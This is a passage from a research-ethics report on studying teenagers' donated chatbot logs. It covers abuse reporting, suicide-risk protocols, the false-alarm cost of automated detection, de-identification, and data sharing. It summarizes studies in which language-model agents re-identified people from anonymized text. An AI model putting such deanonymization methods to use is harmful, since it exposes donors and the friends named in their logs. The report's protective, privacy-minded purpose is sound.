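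Some researchers have tried to avoid learning about abuse. Resnik and Randall describe a long-term study by Kotch and colleagues of families at risk of child maltreatment, in which interviewers could not see children's answers to the most sensitive questions. Kotch argued that reports break confidentiality, can provoke a parent to retaliate, and are mostly unsubstantiated, and that child protection agencies often fail to protect children. Despite this precaution, five of the 442 children interviewed, about 1%, said things that led to reports. Investigators substantiated one. The other four may still have been true, since investigators can also fail to substantiate a report because they can't find enough evidence.

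Resnik and Randall conclude that researchers should report suspected abuse even where the law doesn't require it, though they need not look for abuse when it isn't part of the study. They respond to the worry that a parent will retaliate by placing the responsibility on the parent and the state. They are right about who is to blame, but that does little to help a 14-year-old who has to go home that evening. A researcher who foresees retaliation should at least warn the agency and ask for a safety plan before anyone visits the family.

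When researchers can identify a child who is currently being abused, protecting the child seems more important than having a more complete dataset. The researcher may be the only adult who knows, and the teenager may be staying silent out of fear of the abuser. The case for reporting is weaker when a story has only a faint connection to real life, or when an older teenager is safe and doesn't want an investigation. If the law allows discretion in such cases, researchers should use it.

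A study that only measures how common abuse is could collect answers without identities. The Global Early Adolescent Study suggests doing this if researchers don't need to link the answers to other data, and giving everyone information about where to get help. For chat logs, software on the teenager's device could send researchers a category instead of the text. A lawyer would have to confirm that this design didn't trigger a duty to report. Abused teenagers would also receive only a list of phone numbers, because nobody would know to contact them, so a team that could offer real help should hesitate to choose this design.

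Teenagers and parents need to know the reporting rule before they agree to any study. *How should researchers proceed if they suspect neglect or abuse* describes a study in which researchers found possible abuse, but the permission form had not mentioned reporting. The ethicists they consulted found no legal duty to report it but advised them to do so anyway, to protect the child. The University of California, Berkeley requires information about mandated reporting in the forms for every study with children, according to Resnik and Randall, while Furman University requires it only when researchers have a reasonable chance of learning about abuse. A study of full chat logs would need it under either policy. The form should name the agency that would receive a report and state whether the team will try to speak to the teenager first. A Certificate of Confidentiality, a federal protection for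 research data, does not cancel a state's reporting requirement, so the form shouldn't imply that it does.

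## Responding to suicide risk, threats and distress

A researcher who reads that a teenager is considering suicide or threatening a classmate often has no legal duty to report it. Some states require therapists to act when a patient threatens an identifiable person, but those laws may not apply to a researcher who has never treated the teenager.

The researcher still has an ethical duty to respond. A phone call takes less than an hour and could save a life, and the researcher may be the only adult who knows about the risk. The team also asked for the conversations, so a teenager who donates one about a suicide plan could reasonably expect whoever reads it to respond.

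The extent of this duty is less clear. Figueroa, Ramos and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing youth co-design of ethical guidelines for AI-powered digital mental health tools*, point out that researchers who track young people's behavior may come across suicidal thoughts, cyberbullying or severe drug use without a plan for responding. They found no clear guidance on whether to report such things, or to whom. But *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* argues that contacting participants every time they reported hurting themselves would defeat the purpose of a study of self-injury and might discourage them from reporting it. It argues that contact may be appropriate when someone reports strong suicidal intent.

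A safety protocol sets out in advance the threshold for acting, who will act, how quickly and how, but researchers often publish little about their protocols. *A Systematic Review of Ecological Momentary Assessment Procedures of Self-Harm* (Martin, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2026) covered 79 studies in which young people reported on self-harm during their daily lives. More than half of those studies gave no detailed safety procedures.

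### What experts agree on

The main guidance is *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (Nock, Kleiman and colleagues, 2020). Nock and colleagues brought together scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people who had been suicidal. Twenty-four experts answered an anonymous survey, most of the group met for a day to discuss the results, and 21 people answered a revised survey. They counted 70% agreement as consensus.

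All the experts thought researchers should tell participants not to rely on the study to keep them safe. About 90% thought that if software can't alert the team, a person should review the data at least every weekday. When a team learns that a participant is at imminent risk, 94% wanted a response within 24 hours and 72% within 12. The experts accepted automated messages for low and moderate risk, but 94% wanted the team to contact a high-risk participant directly. They also preferred human contact in studies of minors, and agreed that researchers should contact a parent if a high-risk adolescent doesn't respond.

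These standards leave a gap at weekends. Suppose a teenager writes something alarming at 6 p.m. on Friday, an hour after the last review. The team could next check at 9 a.m. on Monday and respond at 9 p.m., 75 hours after the message, and still meet both the weekday standard and the 12-hour one, because the 12 hours start when the team learns of the risk.

The experts split evenly on whether to call 911 and ask the police to check on a high-risk participant. Some considered it a last resort, partly because police encounters are more likely to involve force or end in death for people from racial and ethnic minorities. A team should therefore find out before the study starts whether a participant's area has a mobile crisis service that can visit without the police.

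The experts also couldn't agree on how to sort people into risk levels. They did agree that researchers need to know how much the person wants to die and whether they intend to act, have a plan, and have access to the means. Researchers can ask about all four in a survey, but a chat log contains only what the teenager happened to mention. They can use the log to decide whom to call, but they can't judge the danger until they make the call.

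Nock and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sufficiently discuss issues specific to children, adolescents or social media, so applying their standards to teenagers' chat logs takes some judgment.

### How fast teams respond in practice

*Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment* (Clark, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of suicidal thoughts in LGBTQ+ people aged 13 to 24, designed with advice from 16 parents and 16 young people. Participants answered questions on their phones three times a day, and the protocol sorted their answers into three levels of risk. At the highest level, the participant immediately saw a message and clinical staff received an alert. The staff called within 12 hours, and told an emergency contact if they couldn't reach the participant within two hours of trying.

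Other teams have responded faster. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, trained master's students contacted participants within 15 minutes of an alert, then contacted the parents if they got no reply within another 15 minutes. They reviewed answers three times a day between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. Covering those hours every day takes 84 hours a week, which is more than two full-time jobs for monitoring alone.

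Clark and colleagues cite research in which periods of intense suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average, so even a fast team that calls 12 hours later will often reach the teenager after the worst has passed. The call is still worthwhile because the thoughts can return, but in the meantime, an automatic message with a crisis line and the teenager's own safety plan could help. A safety plan is a short list, written beforehand, of things that help and people to contact.

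Automatic messages may also lead adolescents to change their answers. Martin and colleagues summarize a study of 236 adolescents who had recently been in a psychiatric hospital. The software showed a message after a high-risk answer, and adolescents were more likely than adults to then lower their answer to below the high-risk threshold. Some may have corrected a mistake or felt calmer. Others may have wanted to avoid a phone call, in which case the message led them to hide their risk from the researchers. Interventions don't seem to have driven the adolescents away, since they kept answering surveys at the same rate afterward.

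Some researchers decide not to monitor participants. *SIMON*, a four-week study of suicidal thoughts, followed many of the experts' recommendations but did not respond to participants' answers in real time. The researchers reasoned that there was no agreed way to identify acute risk and that data arrived only when a phone had wifi. Instead, the app showed details of local helplines several times during the study. This is a reasonable choice for a team that can't staff a faster response, as long as participants understand that nobody is monitoring their answers.

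### Live conversations and old logs

The most alarming message in a donated chat log may be a year old, and the teenager may since have recovered, told a parent or become worse. Treating every old message as an emergency would lead to many frightening and pointless calls. Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, cite figures showing that about 20% of American high school students have seriously considered suicide and 9% have attempted it. At those rates, 1,000 donors would include about 200 who had seriously considered suicide and 90 who had attempted it, most of whom would not be in danger on the day they uploaded their files.

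Ignoring old messages would also be a mistake, because a past attempt raises the risk of another. The age of the message should affect how quickly researchers respond and whom they contact, but not whether they respond. The following protocol is a suggestion based on the experts' standards and the studies above.

| | New conversations that arrive during the study | A donated log |
|---|---|---|
| What the team screens | Every new conversation | The whole log, starting with the last 30 days |
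| How soon | Software immediately, and a person every day, including weekends | The last 30 days within 24 hours of upload, the rest within a week |
| Who reviews it | A clinician on call | A clinician |
| Who contacts the teenager | The clinician, within 12 hours, or at once if the teenager has a plan for that day | The clinician, within 12 hours if the message is recent and within a week if it is old |
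| When a parent hears | The teenager has a current plan or intention, or a high-risk teenager can't be reached within two hours | The call reveals a current plan or intention, or the teenager doesn't answer and the message is only days old |
| When emergency services hear | The danger is immediate and no adult can reach the teenager in time | The same |

If telling a parent could make things worse, the clinician should contact the other adult promised in the forms. A teenager who doesn't answer a call about an eight-month-old message has given no sign of current danger, so the team should keep trying to reach the teenager without contacting the parents.

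Researchers who collect old logs have the advantage of controlling when the data arrive. A donation site could accept uploads only from Monday to Thursday, when a clinician is available the next day. The team could also ask every donor about current suicidal thoughts at the time of upload. The answers would be up to date and would cover teenagers who never mentioned suicide to a chatbot. Asking appears safe, since *Effects of frequent assessments* found that repeated questions did not make suicidal thoughts worse.

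Consent forms should explain beforehand how researchers will respond to suicide risk, threats and distress. According to *Protecting suicidal teens in research a daunting task* (2009), Cheryl King, a psychologist who had worked with suicidal teenagers for 20 years, also listed suicide attempts in the forms as an expected outcome in high-risk groups. Otherwise, an ethics committee might assume that the study caused an attempt that would have happened anyway.

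### Threats against other people

A researcher who thinks a teenager may be suicidal should normally speak to the teenager first, but alerting someone who plans to hurt a classmate could put the classmate in more danger. If a teenager has recently named a real person in a log and described a plan, a time and access to a weapon, the clinician should call the police before anyone else. If some of these details are missing, the clinician can consult the university's lawyer and threat assessment team, if it has one, before deciding whether to call the police.

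Most false alarms will come from role-play, so the reviewer should look for links to the teenager's real life, as with suspected abuse. An angry wish without a target or a plan warrants at most a conversation with the teenager, because a police visit could do lasting harm to a 14-year-old who was only venting.

### The cost of automated detection

No clinician can read every page of 1,000 chat logs, so a team will need software to pick out the worrying ones. Suppose that 30 of the 1,000 donors are at acute risk, and that the software flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

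| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At acute risk | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Not at acute risk | 49 | 921 | 970 |
| Total | 76 | 924 | 1,000 |

Only 27 of the 76 flagged donors, just over a third, are at acute risk. The software wrongly flags only 5% of the donors who are not at acute risk, but that group is so large that false alarms outnumber correct ones.

If a clinician spends 20 minutes on each flagged log, the reading takes about 25 hours. If the clinician can rule out 35 of the 49 false alarms from the text, without wrongly dismissing anyone at risk, 41 calls remain. At an hour each, including notes and follow-up, the calls bring the total to about 66 hours. If 50 donors upload their logs each week, the work takes a little more than three hours a week for 20 weeks. If a school campaign brings in all 1,000 logs at once, one clinician can't meet a 12-hour deadline. A team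 should therefore base the number of donors it accepts each week on how many alarms it can handle.

The example assumes that the software makes one decision per donor. If it judged each conversation separately, the false alarms would multiply. The Illinois donors gave an average of 31 conversations each. With a 5% error rate per conversation and independent errors, the software would wrongly flag about 80% of safe donors at least once. False alarms would also accumulate in live monitoring. Screening 1,000 participants every day at 95% specificity would produce about 49 false alarms a day, or nearly 9,000 in six months. A developer who advertises 95% specificity should have to state whether the figure applies to a message, a day or a person.

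False alarms also affect families. Burke and colleagues surveyed 217 American parents who had received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, an app that uses AI to monitor a child's phone. The company makes the alerts highly sensitive, so slang or talk about another person sometimes triggers them. The parents had received an average of about 15 alerts each since subscribing. About a quarter said the latest alert had damaged their child's trust in them, and nearly a third had limited the child's phone use. If researchers immediately called the parents of all 49 falsely flagged donors, then at the same rate about 12 teenagers would trust their parents less because of a false alarm.

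But the same survey also has evidence in favor of alerts. Of the parents, 32% first learned from the alert that their child might be at risk. Most parents told their child that they loved them and asked about it, and 72% thought the alert had brought them closer. Few called 911. Only parents answered, so their children might describe it differently, and the results exclude parents who weren't concerned after reading the alert. On balance, the survey supports calling the teenager before the parent when there is time, and telling the parent when the danger is real.

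The three donors whom the software missed are harder to deal with. Checking a random 100 of the 924 unflagged logs would have less than a 30% chance of finding any of them. Asking every donor about suicidal thoughts would probably find more, and giving everyone the number of a crisis line takes almost no effort. The team could also lower the software's threshold to miss fewer people, but would then have to review more false alarms.

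### When no person reads the data

*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny et al., 2026) tested how much language models can learn about young people's mental health from their private messages. Eighty adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts or behavior donated about 2.4 million Instagram messages and answered eight questionnaires. Ten models, running on the researchers' own secure computers, predicted the answers using messages from a 30-day period. Nobody on the team ever read the messages, which protected both the donors and the friends who had written 68% of the text.

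The table shows how the predictions from the study's best-performing method correlated with the adolescents' own scores. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no relationship, and a negative number means adolescents with higher scores tended to get lower predictions.

| Questionnaire | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Communication about mental health | 0.38 |
| Discrimination | 0.31 |
| Bad experiences with peers | 0.27 |
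| Sleep disturbance | 0.05 |
| Belonging | 0.05 |
| Comparing oneself with others | −0.14 |
| Support from friends | −0.22 |
| Problematic internet use | −0.23 |

The models did best on things that happen in the messages, such as an insult or a conversation about depression, and badly on how the adolescents felt. One model predicted a support score of 3.8 from messages in which friends offered help, but the adolescent had reported 0. Friends may offer more help to those who are struggling most, which could partly explain the negative correlation.

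Several of the errors would matter for a suicide detector. One model combined the donor's replies to friends in crisis with other mentions of suicide and concluded that the donor often discussed mental health problems, although the donor had reported a score of 0. Software could make the same mistake with a chat log, because chatbot users also describe their friends' crises and write dialogue for characters. Models also treated silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. Their predictions usually varied less than the real scores, so the adolescents who were doing worst looked closer to average. A model could therefore fail to identify who needed help even if its predictions were close for most people.

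Ding and colleagues did not test whether the models could detect acute suicide risk, but their results make the 90% and 95% used for sensitivity and specificity in the example look optimistic.

The design also raises the question of whether researchers can avoid a duty to respond by never looking. Researchers can't respond to a particular message without knowing about it, but they are still responsible for deciding not to look. A team that chose this design only to avoid difficult phone calls would be hard to defend, especially if it could afford a clinician.

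Ding and colleagues had better reasons for not reading the messages. Doing so would have exposed thousands of people who had never agreed to take part. Some of the archives began more than six years before the questionnaires, so much of the text was old. The study also recruited the adolescents through clinics that had screened them for depression and suicide risk, so adults had another way to identify those in danger. The paper describes privacy safeguards but no plan for responding to what the models found.

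The distinction between looking at participants' data and not looking is also less clear than it seems. To study the models' reasoning, the researchers read 204 of their explanations, after software had replaced each private message with a label such as "Suicidal ideation". That label was among the most common in the explanations. It may have referred to a friend, or several times to the same message, but a person who reads it still learns something. If a team's software stores a list of participants with high suicide scores, the team has that knowledge even if nobody opens the file.

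A team that wants nobody to read the conversations should therefore tell teenagers and parents plainly that no person will see a cry for help there. It should ask about current danger separately, such as through a short questionnaire that a clinician reviews the same day. It should not calculate suicide risk for individuals unless it is prepared to act on the result.

### How donors feel about rereading their messages

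Taking part in a study can itself upset someone who is in no danger. In a human-computer interaction (HCI) paper, *Toward Trauma-Informed Research Practices with Youth in HCI*, Razi, Seberger and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people aged 13 to 21 about the earlier Instagram project. Twenty-two had donated their messages and marked the unsafe ones, and the other eight had started but not finished.

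Thirteen of the 22 donors said rereading old conversations made them uncomfortable. Five were upset and five were angry, in some cases because they remembered feeling powerless. One asked the interviewer not to put the flagged messages on the screen. Several regretted how they had behaved when they were younger. But all the participants said they didn't regret taking part. Eleven of the 30 said it had improved how they communicated, and 11 had become more cautious about social media or used it less.

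Twenty-one participants assumed that the team would use their data only for research, and 14 emphasized keeping it private. One worried more about the other people in the conversations. None of the eight who dropped out cited distress as the reason. Five had technical problems, two had privacy concerns and one had too few uncomfortable conversations.

These results are encouraging, but they come from volunteers who were mostly interested in online safety and were talking to the team that had run the study. Participants whom the project badly upset might have declined the interview. Razi and colleagues concluded that they should have paid more attention to participants' mental well-being.

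For a chat log study, this means letting teenagers take breaks, skip any conversation and finish on another day. A researcher should offer to stay on the call while participants look through the log, or leave them alone if they prefer. Contact details for crisis support should be visible throughout. Researchers could send a short message a few days later to ask how participants are feeling, since some people become upset only after the session ends. For studies of riskier material, Razi and colleagues recommend a debriefing with a mental health professional.

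### Looking after the people who read the logs

Razi and colleagues also interviewed 12 undergraduate research assistants who had labeled the donated messages. Seven were surprised by how often teenagers ran into risks online, four felt uncomfortable, and two felt sad. Most of the bad feelings came from being unable to help, and they passed quickly. One assistant said the most upsetting messages stayed on their mind for about ten minutes. Two worried about finding something they would have to report.

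The paper reports no evidence that the work traumatized anyone. However, the research assistants were speaking to the team they worked for, and Razi and colleagues acknowledge that people in technical fields may hesitate to admit distress. The paper also cites a study of eight assistants who worked with clinical records of self-harm and suicide attempts, felt unprepared for the detail, and became emotionally exhausted over the months. Chat logs could be more like those records than like Instagram messages, because one teenager may return to the same crisis in dozens of long conversations.

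A team can protect its staff in several ways:

- Describe the material in writing before anyone agrees to read it, and let people decline without giving a reason. Razi and colleagues suggest a consent form for researchers.
- Assign logs in small batches, with a daily limit on reading time.
- Let a reader pass a log to someone else, particularly if it resembles their own experience.
- Hold regular group discussions. In Clark and colleagues' study, a clinical psychologist ran occasional sessions where staff could talk about the difficulties of the work.
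- Pay for counseling outside the team, so that an assistant doesn't have to confide in a supervisor.

A good safety protocol also protects staff, because it gives a research assistant who finds something alarming a person to call and limits their responsibility. The clinician should later tell the assistant that someone has spoken to the teenager, without sharing private details, because the assistant may otherwise keep wondering what happened.

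## Protecting the conversations: removing identities, analysis, storage and sharing

Researchers have to protect a teenager's chat log from the moment it arrives until they delete the last copy. The most familiar protection is secure storage. Razi and colleagues kept donated Instagram messages on cloud servers that their university had approved for restricted data, encrypted them in storage and in transit, and barred staff from downloading them to personal devices. The system also went through the university's security audit. Such measures keep most outsiders away from the data, but they don't help when someone with legitimate access recognizes a donor, or when a published quotation makes a donor identifiable. Researchers therefore also try to make the text itself less revealing.

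### Removing names and other identifiers

De-identification usually starts with software. Pattern matching finds details with a regular format, such as phone numbers and email addresses. Name recognition uses a trained model to find the names of people, places and organizations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* combined the two and replaced the matches with labels such as [PERSON] and [LOCATION]. In many studies, a person then checks the result.

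Here is an invented message from a teenager to a chatbot:

> can u write a text to coach brennan from me, maya. my number is 555-0142. im the only girl wrestler at hc high and i missed state bc my dads bakery burned down the night before

Pattern matching removes the phone number, and name recognition removes the two names. The software could easily miss the school's name, which the writer has abbreviated and typed in lower case.

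> can u write a text to coach [PERSON] from me, [PERSON]. my number is [PHONE]. im the only girl wrestler at hc high and i missed state bc my dads bakery burned down the night before

No personal name remains, but any pupil at the school would know who wrote this. A stranger could probably find out from a local news report of the fire. Removing the school as well would not be enough. If 60 schools in the state have exactly one girl on the wrestling team, the sport leaves only 60 possible writers, and the fire is enough to identify her among them.

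A human reviewer could change the last sentence to "i missed an important competition because of a family emergency". That protects the writer much better, but it removes the detail needed by a researcher studying how girls on mostly male teams use chatbots.

In a real log, the wrestling might come up in January and the fire in March. A reviewer who checks one message at a time could reasonably leave both in, so someone needs to read the whole log. If 600 teenagers each donated 23 conversations, the average for Character.AI in the Illinois project, and each conversation took five minutes to review, the work would take 1,150 hours, or about 29 weeks full-time for one person. A team that can't do this could run the software on everything and have people check only the passages it plans to quote or show to others. It would then have to treat the rest of the text as identifiable.

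Software that removes identifying information still leaves a good deal of sensitive material in conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* used a language model to audit 179,057 donated ChatGPT conversations after this automatic removal and found personal health information in 21% of them. The model rated 3.6%, or about 6,500 conversations, as a high or extreme privacy risk, for reasons that included direct identifiers and precise locations. It may have misjudged some of these, but probably not all.

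### What a model can infer from the rest

A log also contains less obvious clues, such as the writer's interests and style. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested how much a language model could infer from these clues. They had the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age, gender and country. They removed messages in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They then used Llama-3.3-70B, a model anyone can download, to predict each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages.

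The table gives the model's scores on a scale where 1 is perfect. For comparison, it also gives the scores for always guessing the most common answer and for a conventional machine learning model.

| | Most common answer | Conventional model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

When the language model correctly inferred someone's country or gender, it typically did so within the first 5% of their messages. A team therefore can't prevent this by sharing only a short extract from each log.

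The country score overstates the language model's ability, because many of the Brazilians could be identified by their Portuguese. The model did little better than the conventional one on age, and it did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. It also relied heavily on stereotypes. It tended to classify people who asked technical questions as men, and it misclassified half of the women as men.

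None of the participants was a minor, so the model's accuracy with teenagers is unknown. Gender and country also don't reveal someone's name, although they help when combined with other clues. The mistakes matter too, because a team that used a model to fill in its donors' unrecorded genders would probably count some girls who ask about programming as boys.

### Working out who wrote it

Two other studies from 2026 went further and tried to identify particular people. Both used Anthropic's interviews with 1,250 professionals about AI, which the company had published with some details removed. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists and found 24 that mentioned published work. A language model with web search matched six of these to a specific publication. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some of the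 publications were dissertations, which have a single author, so those matches identified the person interviewed.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the same scientists and believe they got nine right. They had to judge the matches by hand, so they can't be certain. For a test with known answers, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology discussion site, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and usernames and asked an AI agent to identify each person from what remained. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to find than most.

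A teenager has no publications and usually no LinkedIn page, so most teenagers would be harder for a stranger to identify than a scientist would be. But the person most likely to try is a classmate or relative, who already knows about the wrestling and the fire. Lermen and colleagues point out that matching gets easier as the number of candidates falls, and a classmate has only a few hundred people to consider.

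The risk also grows with time. Li notes that more of the interviews will become identifiable as the scientists publish the work they described in them. Teenagers' public records grow too. A 14-year-old may have almost none, but by 24 may have a professional profile that lists the school and the wrestling team.

Removing identifiers makes it less likely that a reader will happen to recognize a participant, and it limits the damage from a leak, but researchers should not treat the result as anonymous. Before anyone outside the team sees the text, a colleague could try to identify the writers of a small sample, with the ethics committee's approval and without sending the text to an outside company. If the colleague succeeds even once, the team needs to remove more details or share less of the text.

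### Friends and relatives in the log

Maya's message also tells researchers about her father and her coach, who have not consented to the research. Under US rules, a living person is a research participant if an investigator obtains identifiable private information about them for research. So if a teenager describes a friend's eating disorder in detail, the friend could also be a participant. An ethics committee can waive consent for such people, but only after considering whether the study meets the criteria for a waiver.

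Asking the friends and relatives mentioned in a log for consent would usually make the privacy problem worse, because researchers would have to identify and contact each person and reveal that the teenager had discussed them with a chatbot. It makes more sense to learn as little about them as possible. Software can replace each name with a role, such as "friend 1" or "sister", and use the same label throughout the log so that researchers can follow a friendship over time. The team should not build profiles of these people or quote passages that are mainly about them.

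Replacing names with labels gives limited protection, because a friend who reads a published account of an argument they were in will recognize it whatever the researchers call the people involved. When a donated log includes messages a friend wrote, such as a group chat pasted into ChatGPT, the dataset also contains the friend's own words. Razi and colleagues collected many thousands of conversations that included other people. They describe how donors gave consent or assent, but they don't describe any such step for the people who had written to the donors.

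### Sending text to an outside model, or running one locally

Few teams can label thousands of conversations by hand, so most use a language model. They can either send the text to a company that runs the model or download a model and run it on their own computers.

Maheux and colleagues sent OpenAI's models text that young people had typed, under an agreement that OpenAI would not retain the data. Their system sent only the text needed for the task. An agreement like this is much better than pasting logs into an ordinary chatbot account. If the company keeps nothing, a later data breach can't expose the text and nobody can subpoena it from the company. But researchers have to trust the company to honor the agreement, since they can't inspect its servers. The researchers also gave OpenAI some text that the young people had typed into other companies' apps.

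In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed donated conversations using only downloadable models on their own systems, so no outside model provider received the text. The conversations came from adult users of Character.AI and Replika, and the team looked for signs of emotional overreliance, such as deferring important decisions to the chatbot. In at least one setup, the models satisfactorily detected 12 of the 14 behaviors the team was looking for. The team is less sure about behaviors that only a few users showed.

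Running models locally requires powerful computers and someone who can maintain them. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, the available computers limited the choice to models of a certain size. On the other hand, Zaman and Garimella point out that companies' models may sometimes refuse a task for safety reasons, which could be a serious nuisance in a study of violence or sexual role-play.

Researchers can sometimes use an outside company to store conversations without sending them to one for analysis. Razi and colleagues ruled out cloud-based analysis tools so that no third party would see the messages, but stored them on Amazon's servers under a university contract. A storage provider doesn't normally need to read the text, whereas a company running a language model has to process all of it.

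A local model is the better default for teenagers' full logs because Nguyen and colleagues found that downloadable models can do much of this work. If a local model performs badly on a test sample, an outside one may be justified, as long as the company agrees not to keep any data and the team removes identifiers first. The permission and assent forms should name the company, because a teenager willing to share a conversation with a university might not want to share it with another AI company.

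### Exact, paraphrased and invented quotations

Readers want to see what teenagers wrote, and a percentage alone can mislead them. But a quotation can identify its writer even if the rest of the log stays private. Researchers have dealt with this risk in several ways.

| | What it protects | What readers can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words, edited to remove identifying details | Little, if someone has seen the text before | What the researchers removed |
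| Paraphrase | The writer's exact words, but not a distinctive story | Tone, slang and how far the meaning has shifted |
| Invented example | Every writer's words and, if done well, every writer's story | Whether anyone wrote anything quite like it |

*From Retrieval to Synthesis*, the study of 36 American undergraduates' ChatGPT histories, printed exact prompts after removing details such as places that could show where a student lives. Students can still recognize their own prompts, and so can anyone they have shown them to. In one prompt, a student asked for help with an email to a professor that mentioned the student's mental health. Many students send such emails, so the professor probably couldn't be sure who wrote this one, but might be able to identify the writer of a more unusual request. The chatbot company could also search its own records for the exact words.

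Nguyen and colleagues lightly paraphrased the excerpts they published, even though the original ethics approval covered publishing excerpts. Paraphrasing prevents anyone from finding the conversation by searching for its exact words. It is less effective against tools like those Lermen and colleagues tested, which compare the meaning of texts. Changing a few words in Maya's message would not hide her, because the message would still describe a bakery that burned down the night before the competition.

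Maheux and colleagues invented their examples because the young people had not consented to direct quotation. They combined features of many real messages and revised the results over several meetings to match the style and content of the originals. No child can find their own words in the paper, but readers have to trust the team's judgment of what is typical. Combining messages could also join one user's violence with another's romance, a mixture no child ever wrote. Most of the researchers work for Aura, which sells parental monitoring, so a skeptical reader might ask whether the examples are more alarming than the real messages.

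Someone outside the team could resolve this doubt by signing a confidentiality agreement, comparing the invented examples with a sample of the original messages, and reporting whether the examples represent them fairly. The paper could also state roughly how many real messages resemble each example.

When teenagers have donated their own logs, thorough paraphrasing seems the best default. The team could change details that don't affect the point, such as which sport a teenager plays, and say so in the paper. It should quote exact words only when the wording matters and the teenager has seen the passage and agreed to its publication. Even then, it should not quote a passage that would expose someone else.

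### Open, restricted and no sharing

Other researchers can check a study properly only if they can see its data. They may also be able to use the data to answer new questions without collecting more private conversations from teenagers. But published data can't be taken back. Four of the research teams already mentioned chose quite different policies on sharing.

| Team or study | What other researchers can get | Conditions |
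|---|---|---|
| *From Retrieval to Synthesis* | Planned release of the full de-identified dataset | None described, but the team will first remove anything that could plausibly identify a student |
| Razi and colleagues | Possibly the de-identified messages | A record of relevant publications, ethics approval and a signed agreement |
| Maheux and colleagues | Totals, but no text | A reasonable request and a signed agreement |
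| Zaman and Garimella | Code and a mock file, but no conversations | None for the code |

The plan to release the students' messages is the hardest to defend. Their consent form mentioned future research and sharing "in aggregated form", which many students would have taken to mean totals. The released file would also group each student's messages under one ID, so anyone who recognized a single message could read everything else that student had donated.

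Anthropic's interviews show that consent doesn't always settle the matter. When Li reported the matches, the company replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described its removal of details as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". This is a reasonable defense if people know before they speak that the public will read their answers. It wouldn't work for donated chat logs, because teenagers wrote those conversations before they had heard of the study.

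Restricted access is a good compromise for most studies of teenagers' logs. Zaman and Garimella recommend controlled environments, where approved researchers can analyze the text without taking a copy, and agreements that prohibit identifying or profiling anyone. The team that collected the data could also publish its labels and counts openly, after merging any group small enough to identify individuals. Maheux and colleagues merged groups in this way for the 98 users whose recorded age was under 10.

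Researchers can also share logs without publishing a dataset. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu and colleagues removed identifying information by hand before showing excerpts from the donated Character.AI conversations to parents and experts in developmental psychology. The researchers chose eight excerpts, and each person in the main study read up to four. Participants also received links to the full conversations for context.

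Offering context made sense because parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide or flirtation as high risk, whereas the experts looked for patterns over time, which a short excerpt can't show. But the links gave people recruited through an online panel access to far more of a teenager's writing than the interview required. The paper's account of the donation doesn't mention whether donors knew that parents from other families would read their conversations. Many teenagers would probably mind those parents reading the text more than another psychologist reading it.

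The interviewer could more safely show a longer passage on screen during the call and summarize the rest, without giving out a link. Researchers should also ask separately on the assent form whether people outside the research team may read excerpts. A teenager who says no could still take part in everything else.

### The Certificate of Confidentiality

A court can order researchers to hand over data, even if they have stored it securely. A prosecutor, for example, might seek a teenager's messages about drugs. In the United States, the main protection is a Certificate of Confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research.

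According to NIH's *Certificates of Confidentiality Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, a Certificate covers health-related research, including behavioral research, that uses identifiable, sensitive information. It bars researchers from disclosing that information in response to legal demands such as subpoenas. The federal statute counts information as identifiable if there is even a very small risk that someone could combine it with other sources to work out whose it is. Most chat logs would meet that definition even with the names removed.

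The statute still allows disclosure when:

- a federal, state or local law requires it, such as a law on reporting child abuse, although this exception doesn't cover demands in court proceedings;
- the participant consents;
- the participant's medical treatment makes it necessary and the participant consents; or
- other researchers will use the information in studies that follow the federal rules on research with people.

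These exceptions affect the safety protocol because the law usually doesn't require a researcher to tell a parent that a teenager is planning suicide. A team with a Certificate would therefore normally need consent to do so. The permission and assent forms should ask both the parent and the teenager to agree to this disclosure, not just warn them that it may happen. It is less clear whether a parent could later consent to releasing a teenager's log against the teenager's wishes. A team should get legal advice on this before it promises the teenager anything.

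The Certificate protects only the researchers' copy. A lawyer who can't get the log from the university can still try the chatbot company or ask a judge to order the family to produce the teenager's phone. The Certificate also doesn't prevent a hacker from stealing the log or a careless employee from leaking it.

Studies that NIH funds receive a Certificate automatically. Others can ask for one, and the Instagram project obtained one although its money came from the National Science Foundation and a private foundation. For a study with no federal funding, the process is roughly as follows:

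1. The team checks that its research fits NIH's mission. A study of companion chatbots and mental health probably would, but a study of how teenagers phrase homework questions might not.
2. It gets approval from its ethics committee. BYU IRB's *Certificates of Confidentiality (CoC)*, guidance from Brigham Young University, tells researchers to apply only after this step.
3. It selects "Non-federal" as the source of funding in NIH's online system and answers questions about eligibility.
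4. An official at the university checks the request, formally accepts the university's obligations and submits it to NIH.
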